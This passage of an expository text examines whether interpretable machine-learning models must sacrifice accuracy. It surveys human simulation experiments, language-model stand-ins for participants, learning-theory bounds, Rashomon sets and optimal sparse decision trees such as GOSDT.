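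Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, for every type of model, but their accuracy fell clearly only for trees. They did badly on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. None of the trees or regressions was that large, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of model family. It also could not reveal a trade-off between interpretability and model accuracy, because Slack and colleagues had made the data so simple that all three models classified the test cases perfectly.

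Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied one type of model, the decision set, and varied its form. A decision set is a collection of if-then rules. The researchers wrote the rules themselves but told participants that a machine had learned them by studying aliens. Some rules recommended meals and others medicines. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to use the rules. The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but analyzed data from only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

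Longer rule sets slowed people down slightly. Going from two rules to ten added an estimated eight or nine seconds to an answer, and the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. New concepts slowed people down more. For example, a bank's rules might define a "strained" borrower as one with late payments and a high debt ratio, and then refer to strained borrowers in later rules. Going from one such concept to five added about 24 seconds. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out wherever it applied than when it was named and defined separately. Repeating a single condition in several rules made no clear difference.

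Extra complexity, up to ten rules, slowed people down, but none of these changes had a statistically clear effect on the share of correct answers, at least among those who had passed the practice questions. A limit on the number of rules is easy for an algorithm to enforce, but a limit on new concepts would save readers more time, which matters when setting the complexity limit k in the gap defined earlier.

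People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation, depending on the experiment, and they got more of the counterfactual questions wrong. This happened even though a counterfactual question had only two possible answers, while forward simulation required choosing the right categories from a list.

### Apartment prices with the weights on show

Outside the laboratory, people rarely run a model by hand; they see its output and decide what to do with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simple, visible model helps people make such decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor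 area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its output.

The two versions were almost equally accurate, each explaining 82 per cent of the variance in prices. On the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, their outputs were identical after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups on these apartments must therefore come from how the researchers presented the model.

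In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the group that saw the two-feature model's weights was the best at predicting its output. That model's rule is easy to remember, since it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a constant. The group that saw all eight weights of the larger model was the worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. Each term of the eight-feature model is easy to inspect, but adding eight of them in one's head is hard. One weight was also puzzling because it subtracted money for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms. Lipton illustrated this problem with flu vaccination, where the sign of a weight depends on which other features are present.

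Predicting the model's output more accurately did not lead participants to make better decisions. On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output followed theirs. Every group with a model did better than a group without one, but participants would have done even better, on average, if they had accepted the model's price unchanged.

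The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

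In a third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between visible and hidden weights disappeared. One possible explanation was that people who are busy reading weights overlook an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this by warning some of them about the combination. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they had not been warned, but made no clear difference among those who had. Anchoring may also have affected the first two experiments, because participants wrote down their prediction of the model's price before giving their own. Those who understood the model best had therefore just written down a price that was too high.

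These results weaken the argument that interpretable models let users catch errors as they arise. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves found, by reading the weights, that the model overvalued bathrooms. They designed the apartment to exploit this flaw, which they say would have been harder with a black box. Rudin's case for interpretable models depends largely on analysts inspecting and revising a model before anyone uses it, which the experiments did not test.

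### Explaining a black box to a participant

The trade-off would matter much less if a post-hoc explanation let people predict a black box's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for 39 tests in all.

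In the forward task, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. The explained examples had to be separate from the test cases because some explanations include the network's predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. The network was correct on half of the cases, so students could not succeed by always giving the true answer.

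The students tried four kinds of explanation and a combination of all four. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour near one input and reports the weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the network's output will very probably stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the students' accuracy across forward and counterfactual tasks.

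| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Before seeing the explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on income records. Each change in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 points, so only LIME on the income records shows a clear gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by task instead, they also found a gain of 9.5 points for the prototype method on counterfactual questions. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore positive, and chance alone would produce about one on average. With so few students, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the other methods.

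One of the reviews shows how an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the network's output. The network rated the review positive, and Anchor attributed this to the word "bittersweet". The counterfactual version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the new version. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

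*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a better chance to learn how a model behaves. Its 173 participants worked for about 90 minutes with models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60 per cent of the time on this task, so participants could not rely much on their own judgement. During training, they could edit a review and immediately see how the model's output and the explanation changed. On average, each participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

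Even so, no explanation clearly improved forward simulation. For BERT, a neural language model that the researchers had trained on the reviews, participants without explanations guessed 57 per cent of the outputs correctly. The study tested five kinds of explanation in all, each giving evidence about a model's weights or words, and the groups that saw explanations for BERT scored between 56 and 61 per cent.

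The result was different in the editing task, where participants had to reword a review to lower BERT's confidence in its original answer without changing the experience described. The most helpful explanation came from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and which agreed with it on about 88 per cent of a large set of other reviews. One group saw the linear model's weights as highlights, along with lists of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each answer. In later tests without explanations, this group reversed BERT's answer on 32 per cent of reviews, compared with 12 per cent for the group that had never seen explanations.

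The participants had learned which words push BERT towards "fake" or "genuine", but this was not enough to work out how all the words in a review would add up. Arora and colleagues conclude that editing is a more sensitive measure of understanding than simulation. The two are also different abilities, so such explanations might be a good deal of help to an applicant who wants to influence a bank's model but would do little to help the bank's staff anticipate its decisions.

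### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are expensive, so they often have few participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the participants with large language models. The language model reads a description of the task and examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, then predicts that model's outputs for new cases. An explanation scores well if it improves these predictions. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, models and explanation methods with one commercial language model for about seven dollars. They found consistent rankings of the explanation methods, but present the approach as preparation for human studies, not a substitute.

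In a follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with other language models and again found that explanations improved the predictions only slightly. They suspected that the language models were mostly making their own classifications of the texts and making little use of the evidence about the model they were supposed to predict.

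In one version of the test, the language model received the task description and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the other model's outputs. It still predicted more than 70 per cent of those outputs correctly on several datasets. The other model had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would score 50 per cent. To score 70 per cent, the language model had to predict at least 40 per cent of the errors, even if it predicted every correct output. The same cases were apparently difficult for both models. Very different explanations could also lead to the same score. For a classifier that identifies people's occupations from short biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words about teeth and another with words about professors and scholarship, and both averaged 71 per cent on that group of occupations.

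The usual way to prevent the language model from solving the task directly is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that it has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only gave the real name for each label, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine explanation method because revealing the names let the language model solve the task directly again.

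The shortcut remains a hypothesis. The language models had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason step by step, and one of the four did not follow the general pattern. Explanations also helped more when the classification was difficult, as in telling anger from annoyance. But the results show why human experiments need invented aliens and meaningless column names, since a person who already knows the answer also has little reason to consult the explanation.

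### Both axes in one study

In the hotel-review experiment, Arora and colleagues used a logistic regression with one weight per word as well as BERT. BERT classified 89.8 per cent of the reviews correctly and the logistic regression 87.8 per cent. The familiar trade-off curve implies that the less accurate linear model should have been easier to predict. But without explanations, participants guessed 53 per cent of its outputs correctly, compared with 57 per cent for BERT. Those who saw the linear model's weights during training guessed 54.5 per cent of its outputs correctly. The groups had only about 25 members and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so BERT may not really have been easier to predict, but there is no sign that the linear model was. A review contains too many words for anyone to add up their weights from memory.

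Bell and colleagues (2022) measured both the accuracy and the explainability of models in two public-policy settings. They defined explainability as how well a person who works with a model understands it. Their measures included objective ones, such as whether people could predict the model's output or name its most important feature, and subjective ones, such as how well people felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Black-box models could be as explainable to people as the models usually called interpretable.

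Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons: the supposedly interpretable models have weaknesses of their own, and extra information about a model can confuse people. The apartment experiments support both, since people who saw eight weights predicted the model worse than people who saw none. Bell and colleagues' finding is harder to reconcile with the clear advantage that Slack and colleagues found for small trees over small networks, but participants in the Slack study had to carry out a model's calculations. Someone who only has to name the most important feature may not need to follow a calculation, and a chart of feature importance can be as easy to read for a forest as for a linear model. How explainable a model family appears therefore depends partly on the task.

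Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) also studied performance together with explainability as users perceive it. Their title, *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, rejects the fixed ranking on the figure's explainability axis. However, perceived explainability should be considered separately from success at simulation, because people may feel that they understand a model and still be unable to predict its output. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the film reviews, raising a rating from four to five corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

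### What a correct prediction leaves out

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who had never seen the model before and had no stake in it. A credit analyst who uses the same scorecard every day would learn it much better. A pilot for the apartment study's third experiment provides weak evidence of this. After a few examples, people who had seen the weights of the two-feature model began to price new apartments much as the model did, before they saw its output. An online session cannot show how much of a 162-weight scorecard an analyst would learn in a year.

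The models that people ran by hand were also very small. The largest had five columns, ten rules or eight features, and none was a random forest. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the models for which the trade-off is supposed to matter most. No experiment is needed to show that people cannot work through 500 trees by hand, but these experiments show that people start to fail with much smaller models that fit on a single page.

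More information about a model does not reliably help people understand it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood a chart of feature importance more accurately than a display of the model's architecture, even though the architecture contained complete information about the model.

Simulation also measures only one kind of understanding. Breiman's Colorado judge learned something true about District N from a single split, but probably could not have predicted the tree's output for most trials. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's model uses the applicant's postcode. If the model is a scorecard, the regulator can find out by reading the list of conditions, without calculating anything. A loan officer may correctly predict 95 per cent of the model's decisions without ever noticing that the postcode affects the other 5 per cent.

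## Theory of when simplicity costs accuracy

The theoretical argument for a trade-off is that the gap defined earlier cannot be negative, because the best model within a complexity limit never beats the best model without one. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the argument in terms of expressivity, the range of functions that a class of models can represent. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are highly expressive but hard to interpret. A formula that a physicist chooses in advance is easy to interpret but can represent only a narrow range of functions. The paper recommends the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem.

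The argument is sound, but it compares the best model in each class, which a bank never has. The bank's software selects a model using data on a limited number of past borrowers, and a larger class contains more poor models that it could select by mistake.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out what this means for interpretability without defining the term. They assume only that someone can label each model in a class as interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. Demanding interpretability then means that the software may choose only from the interpretable models. To compare the two situations, they use a standard result from learning theory, which splits a model's excess error, the amount by which it exceeds the error of the best possible rule, into two parts:

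excess error = (lowest error in the class − error of the best possible rule) + (error of the chosen model − lowest error in the class)

The first bracket is the approximation error. It does not depend on the training data, and restricting the choice to interpretable models cannot lower it. The second bracket is the estimation error, the added error from choosing a model using a limited sample. The restriction often lowers this error. The interpretable model predicts better whenever the restriction lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

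Suppose a bank's records have ten yes-or-no columns, which makes 1,024 kinds of applicant, all equally common. Applicants with late payments default 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, except in a tenth of the kinds, scattered without pattern, where the two rates are swapped. The best possible rule predicts the more common outcome for each kind and misclassifies 40 per cent of applicants. A tree that splits only on late payments predicts the less common outcome for the exceptions, so its error is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 per cent. Its approximation error is the 2-point difference from the best possible rule. A look-up table with a separate entry for each kind can represent the best possible rule, so its approximation error is zero.

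The tree has almost no estimation error, since even with a thousand records, each of its two leaves gets about 500. The look-up table learns each entry from the records of a single kind of applicant. With one record per kind, 40 per cent of the entries are wrong, and a wrong entry raises the error for that kind from 40 to 60 per cent. This adds 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points to the table's error.

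| Records | Records per kind | One-question tree, error on new cases (%) | Look-up table, error on new cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| 11,264 | 11 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| 41,984 | 41 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| 103,424 | 101 | 42.0 | 40.4 |

The tree is more accurate than the look-up table until the bank has about 40 records of each kind of applicant, after which the table is more accurate. The simpler model would therefore improve accuracy for a bank with 10,000 borrowers, but a bank with 100,000 similar borrowers would lose accuracy by choosing it. Real black boxes need fewer records than the look-up table because a forest or a network estimates the risk of one kind of applicant partly from records of similar kinds, on the assumption that their risks are similar.

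The general theory has the same structure. A common measure of a class's capacity is its VC dimension, d, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. The look-up table has a d of 1,024, and the one-question tree has a d of 2. With m training cases, the estimation error is at most about √(d/m), ignoring constants. Once m is much larger than d for both classes, their estimation errors are small and they differ only in approximation error. With less data, the outcome depends on the problem, and Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur.

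Their analysis also includes a case where the larger class has the advantage despite limited data. If a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink like d/m, which is much faster than √(d/m). With 100,000 training cases, and ignoring constants again, the bound is 0.01 for a complex class with d = 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect model, and about 0.03 for a simple class with d = 100 that does not. The complex class then has both lower approximation error and a better guarantee on estimation error. This can happen only if the inputs almost fully determine the outcome, since otherwise no model is nearly perfect.

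### Double descent

In the usual textbook account, test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit the noise in the training data. However, once a model has enough weights to fit every training case exactly, making it larger often lowers the test error again, sometimes below the earlier minimum. Researchers call this double descent.

Linear regression is enough to produce the effect. Suppose that there are n records and p columns, that the columns are independent and normally distributed, and that the noise in the outcome has variance σ². When many sets of weights fit the data exactly, the software chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise in the training data then adds the following amount to the expected squared error on new cases:

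σ² × p / (n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

σ² × n / (p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

With 100 records, noise adds about 1.0σ² for 50 columns, 10σ² for 90 columns, 11σ² for 110 columns and only 0.11σ² for 1,000 columns. When there are about as many columns as records, few choices of weights fit the data, and the weights may have to be very large to fit the noise. With 1,000 columns there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over many of them. Small weights also make the model underestimate real effects, which the formula leaves out, so a model with 1,000 columns may still predict badly.

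Double descent means that the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to its estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues similarly note that their bounds cover the worst model in a class, and that the model an algorithm returns may do much better. A huge network therefore does not necessarily overfit a modest dataset, and a small model is not necessarily safer. But double descent concerns large and small models of one family, so it does not show how a large network would compare with the best scorecard or GAM for the same data.

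### Patterns that defeat small models

For some patterns, no model in a simple class is accurate, however much data there is. The standard example is parity. Suppose each case has ten columns of zeros and ones, and the outcome is yes if the number of ones is odd. Changing any single column reverses the outcome, so if a path in a decision tree skips a column, its leaf contains equally many yes and no cases, and the leaf's prediction is right for half of them. A tree that is always right must therefore test all ten columns on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A tree with 512 leaves that tests nine columns on every path is right only half the time.

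Additive models also fail. Half of the 1,024 possible cases have an odd number of ones, and the proportion stays at half after fixing the values of up to nine columns. Each column is uninformative by itself, so a logistic regression fitted to all the cases gives every column a weight of zero and can only guess. A GAM has ten flat curves, and adding terms for pairs of columns does not help. A linear rule chosen by hand can do somewhat better. Answering yes whenever at least five columns are 1 is right for 638 of the 1,024 cases, or 62 per cent, but the usual fitting procedure does not produce this rule.

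A neural network with a single layer of ten hidden units can represent parity exactly. If s is the number of ones, the sum

s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − … − 2 max(0, s − 9)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even, and each term needs one unit.

Parity is still easy for a person, who can count the ones and check whether the total is odd. If an analyst adds a column that records this, a tree with a single split is always right. The tree needs 1,024 leaves only when it is limited to the original columns, and Hoadley's engineers avoided similar complexity by turning bills and payments into characteristics. Parity is also an extreme case, invented for proofs. In most real tables, at least some columns are informative by themselves, and small trees and additive models can use them.

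In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied more generally when a small tree can approximate a fixed rule. Their trees can use any question from a given list, and they measure a tree by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. For example, the rule might be to accept applicants whose points lie inside a circle on a plot of debt ratio against account age.

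- If the tree may ask only about debt ratio, it cannot distinguish two applicants with the same ratio and different account ages, so for some populations no tree comes close to the rule.
- If the questions can combine both columns, so that each draws a straight line across the plot, the tree can approximate the circle by a polygon. It can become as accurate as anyone likes, but the polygon needs more sides the closer the applicants lie to the circle, so no fixed depth is enough for every population.
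- If no applicants lie in a thin band just outside the circle, one polygon fits inside the band and is always right. A fixed depth is then enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues prove that these are the only possibilities for any list of questions with a finite VC dimension. No rule can have a required depth that grows slowly and predictably with the desired accuracy, because if any such guarantee holds, then some fixed depth is enough. That fixed depth may still be too large for a person to follow. Parity belongs to the last group because ten questions are always enough, but its tree has 1,024 leaves.

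### Rashomon sets

The philosophical paper *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as the situation in which the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. On this view, whether there is a trade-off depends heavily on how large and varied that set is. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

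Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave the idea a precise form. For a class of models F, a training set and a margin θ, they define

Rashomon set = all models in F whose training error is at most the lowest training error in F plus θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

Suppose a class contains a million trees, the best one misclassifies 24 per cent of the training cases, and θ is one percentage point. If 5,000 trees have an error of 25 per cent or less, the Rashomon ratio is 0.005. For classes with continuous weights, the ratio uses volumes instead of counts.

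*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with 23 columns of credit data from FICO. Seven kinds of model ranged in accuracy from 69.7 per cent for a random forest to 73.8 per cent for an interpretable model that combines several small additive scores. Most of the differences were within the variation between test samples. The models also relied on different columns. Boosted trees depended most on an external estimate of the applicant's risk, and logistic regression on a measure of revolving debt.

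A large set of good models is likely to contain a simple one if the simple models are, roughly speaking, scattered at random among the complex ones. If 1 per cent of the complex class is good and there are 500 simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of the class is good, the chance is about 39 per cent. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind but admit that the assumption is artificial, since nobody chooses a class of simple models at random.

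Their main argument relies on distances between models rather than on chance. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ. The argument assumes that every model in the Rashomon set of the complex class has a simple model within a distance δ. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Suppose that ten balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping. Each ball contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within δ. Since the balls do not overlap, the set contains at least ten different simple models with nearly the lowest training error. Because these models come from a small class, their error on new cases should be close to their training error.

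This argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models are close to complex ones. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour within δ, smoothness alone guarantees that the neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher, and the size of the Rashomon set matters only because it decides whether Kδ is within the margin. But the dispute is more or less about whether δ is small for models that a person can follow. Semenova and colleagues list an approximation result for models that divide the input space into N fixed pieces and give a constant output on each. With d columns, the guaranteed error shrinks like N^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many pieces with one column, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many with ten. Such guarantees allow for the worst case, and far fewer pieces are enough if only a few columns matter.

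Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and the usual range of methods. They suggest testing indirectly, by checking whether several very different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for. This is sensible advice for a bank, but algorithms can also perform equally well because they have all missed the same pattern.

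### Noisy and determined outcomes

A simple model can disagree with the best possible rule on many cases and still be almost as accurate, provided that those cases are close to toss-ups. Let p be the true probability of a yes for a given case. The best rule answers yes if p is above one half. A model that gives the opposite answer raises the expected error on that case by |2p − 1|, the difference between the chances of the two outcomes. Suppose that a scorecard disagrees with the best rule on 5 per cent of applicants, and that for all of them the true odds are 55 to 45. The scorecard loses

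0.05 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. If the columns fully determined the outcome, the best rule would always be right, and the same disagreement would cost 5 points.

The loss in this calculation depends on the noise in the cases where the two models disagree. A hospital's data may be very noisy on average and still include a small group of patients whose outcomes are almost certain, but only to a model that detects an unusual combination of test results. If the simple model predicts the less likely outcome for 5 per cent of the patients, and their true odds are 95 to 5, it loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. The loss also depends on the metric. A model that gives an applicant a 55 per cent risk of default when the true risk is 95 per cent still makes the right yes-or-no prediction, so it loses no accuracy in this sense, but it could rank applicants badly or lead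 the bank to charge the wrong interest rate.

Noise also makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose that 20 per cent of the outcomes, chosen at random, are reversed. A model that was wrong in 10 per cent of cases now appears wrong in 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 26 per cent, and one that was wrong in 15 per cent appears wrong in 29 per cent. The difference has shrunk from five points to three, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

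*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four steps by which noise can lead an analyst to a simpler model.

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's loss. For a model that is wrong with probability r, the variance is r(1 − r), so the clerk's mistakes raise it from 0.09 to about 0.19 for the better of the two models.
2. Higher variance tends to widen the difference between a model's error on the training data and its error on new cases.
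3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best, so the Rashomon ratio is higher. By the covering argument, an even simpler model may then be good enough.

The evidence for these steps is mixed. Semenova and colleagues prove the first for several kinds of noise, including random reversals. For the second, they show that an upper bound on the difference rises with the variance. On four datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees as the researchers reversed more of the outcomes. They prove the last step for decision trees under certain conditions, including that every leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set has a clear majority. On 19 datasets, they also found that the ratio fell as the models became more complex.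 They state that the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

A high ratio in the simpler class means that many simple models perform nearly as well as the best simple model, which may itself perform much worse than the best complex one. The analyst compares the two classes by cross-validation, and whether the simpler one does better depends on the amount of data. In the earlier example, a bank with 11,000 records would choose the one-question tree over the look-up table, but with 100,000 records from equally noisy borrowers it would choose the table. A complex model needs more data when the data are noisy, but a large lender may have enough.

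### Does the Rashomon effect remove the trade-off?

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the strongest claim for this theory, that "the Rashomon Effect nullifies the Occam Dilemma". She argues that a large Rashomon effect is incompatible with Breiman's rule that accurate models must be complex, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple. Her claim requires enough noise to produce a Rashomon effect and a simple class that can approximate the complex one.

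She also explains why Breiman saw a trade-off. By "simple models" he seems to have meant linear models and trees from CART, the tree-growing program he helped write in 1984. CART chooses one split at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree, so its results understate how accurate a small tree can be. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes GAMs and trees optimized by modern programs. Her argument is a good objection to Breiman's evidence, since his table of errors compared forests with single trees of the older kind.

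The general claim is weaker without its conditions, because there can be many good models without any of them being simple. Suppose someone records each of the ten columns in the parity example twice. A tree can use either copy of each column, so at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different trees are always right. This is the Rashomon effect as Breiman described it, many different models with the same minimum error, but every one of these trees has at least 1,024 leaves. The second condition therefore requires the good models to include a region of the class that simple models reach.

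Noise does not remove the trade-off here either, but it makes it much smaller. If the outcome agrees with the parity of the ten columns only 55 per cent of the time, the full tree misclassifies 45 per cent of cases and any smaller tree that skips a column on every path misclassifies 50 per cent, so the gap falls from 50 points to 5. With only one training record for each possible case, the full tree learns so many wrong answers that its error rises to 49.5 per cent, half a point better than the smaller trees. An analyst with so little data would reasonably conclude that there was no trade-off, although a hundred times as much data would reveal one.

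The noise in an outcome also depends on which columns the bank has. Default may look close to random given three columns, but much less random given every transaction in the applicant's account. If better records make the outcome more predictable, noise gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one. Simple models can also succeed for reasons other than noise. Rudin and colleagues point out that the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are not noisy, yet almost any method does well on them because the digits are easy to separate. They also say that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise.

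Rudin uses the same distinction to explain why neural networks dominate some fields and not others. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so complex models can improve accuracy in computer vision and language, while they have made little difference on many noisy tabular datasets. The theory fits this pattern but cannot predict the size of the accuracy gap for a particular dataset. The gap depends on how well simple models approximate the best rule for that dataset, which has to be measured.

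*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) found a modest gap in a field where outcomes are uncertain. It tested a system for decisions about donated kidneys that settled 93.5 per cent of cases by interpretable rules. The average cost of the system's decisions was 9.1 per cent higher than with XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. There was essentially no difference where the system had its stronger form of certification, and most of the gap came from less certain cases. Better rules may exist, but the result shows that noisy outcomes don't guarantee that an interpretable model will perform as well as a complex one.

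A trade-off is much more likely when a simple model has to imitate an existing black box. The simple model must then match the black box's output, which the inputs determine completely, however noisy the original outcomes were. If a scorecard disagrees with a random forest on 5 per cent of applicants, every disagreement counts as an error, even if those applicants were as likely to default as to repay and the scorecard predicts defaults almost as well as the forest. Rudin and colleagues accept this and conclude that fitting a simple model to real outcomes is a different and easier task than explaining an existing model. A poor imitation of a black box is therefore not evidence that an accurate simple model is impossible.

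Even when an accurate interpretable model exists, the theory gives no method for finding it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with rules that have three alternatives, such as refusing a loan if the applicant has late payments and a high debt ratio, or young accounts and a low income, or two earlier defaults. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can reliably learn to produce such a rule from examples, even if one fits the data perfectly. The problem becomes easy if the method may instead write its answer as a list of triples of conditions, where at least one condition in each triple must hold. With 20 columns there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 triples to consider, and the final list may be far too long for anyone to read. Both forms can express the perfect rule, so the approximation error is the same, and any loss of accuracy from requiring the readable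 form comes from the difficulty of finding the rule.

This hardness result concerns the worst case. Programs often find good small models for real tabular data, but the search takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, a program that searches for the best sparse tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard method but needed up to a hundred times as much computing time.

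## How accurate interpretable models are fitted

A model can predict badly because its form is too simple for the problem, or because the program that fitted it missed a better model of the same form. Rudin blames the fitting for the B that Breiman gave decision trees for prediction, since CART is greedy, choosing the split that looks best at each step and never revising it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone with a poor CART tree cannot tell whether the form or the fitting is at fault, because CART does not show how far its tree is from the best one of that size.

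### A pattern that one split cannot reveal

The simplest case in which greedy splitting fails is exclusive-or, the parity problem with only two columns. Each case has two yes-or-no columns, A and B, and the outcome is yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that the four combinations are equally common. Without any split, a tree is right half the time. After a split on A, each branch still contains equally many yes and no outcomes, and a split on B is just as useless. A program that demands an improvement from every split therefore stops before it starts. Yet a tree that asks about both columns is always right:

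- A = 0 and B = 0: no
- A = 0 and B = 1: yes
- A = 1 and B = 0: yes
- A = 1 and B = 1: no

Some programs keep splitting even when a split improves nothing, and they would find this tree if A and B were the only columns. But real tables have other columns, and if an irrelevant one agrees with the outcome in 52 per cent of the records, a greedy program splits on it before A or B. With fifty such columns, the program may reach its depth limit before it tries A and B. More records would weaken the chance associations but would never make A or B look useful alone.

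Rudin and colleagues give an example from Monk 2, an artificial dataset in which the answer is yes when exactly two of six columns have their first value. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4 per cent of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, which searches for the best whole tree, produced one with 9 leaves that classified 73.2 per cent correctly. The rule closely resembles exclusive-or, so few examples would favour better search more.

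### Searching for the best whole tree

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, which takes its name from the initials of that title. For each tree t it computes

R(t) = (share of training cases that t misclassifies) + λ × (number of leaves of t)

and looks for the tree with the lowest R. The user chooses λ, the price of a leaf. If λ is 0.001 and there are 7,000 training records, an extra leaf has to correct more than seven of them to be worth adding. For exclusive-or with λ = 0.01, the candidates compare as follows.

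| Tree | Leaves | Error | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Split on A only | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Split on A, then on B in one branch | 3 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Split on A, then on B in both branches | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

R rises after the first split and falls only later, so a program has to evaluate more than the first split. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so checking every tree is possible only for the smallest tables. GOSDT avoids most of this checking by keeping two bounds on the best R for every group of cases it considers.

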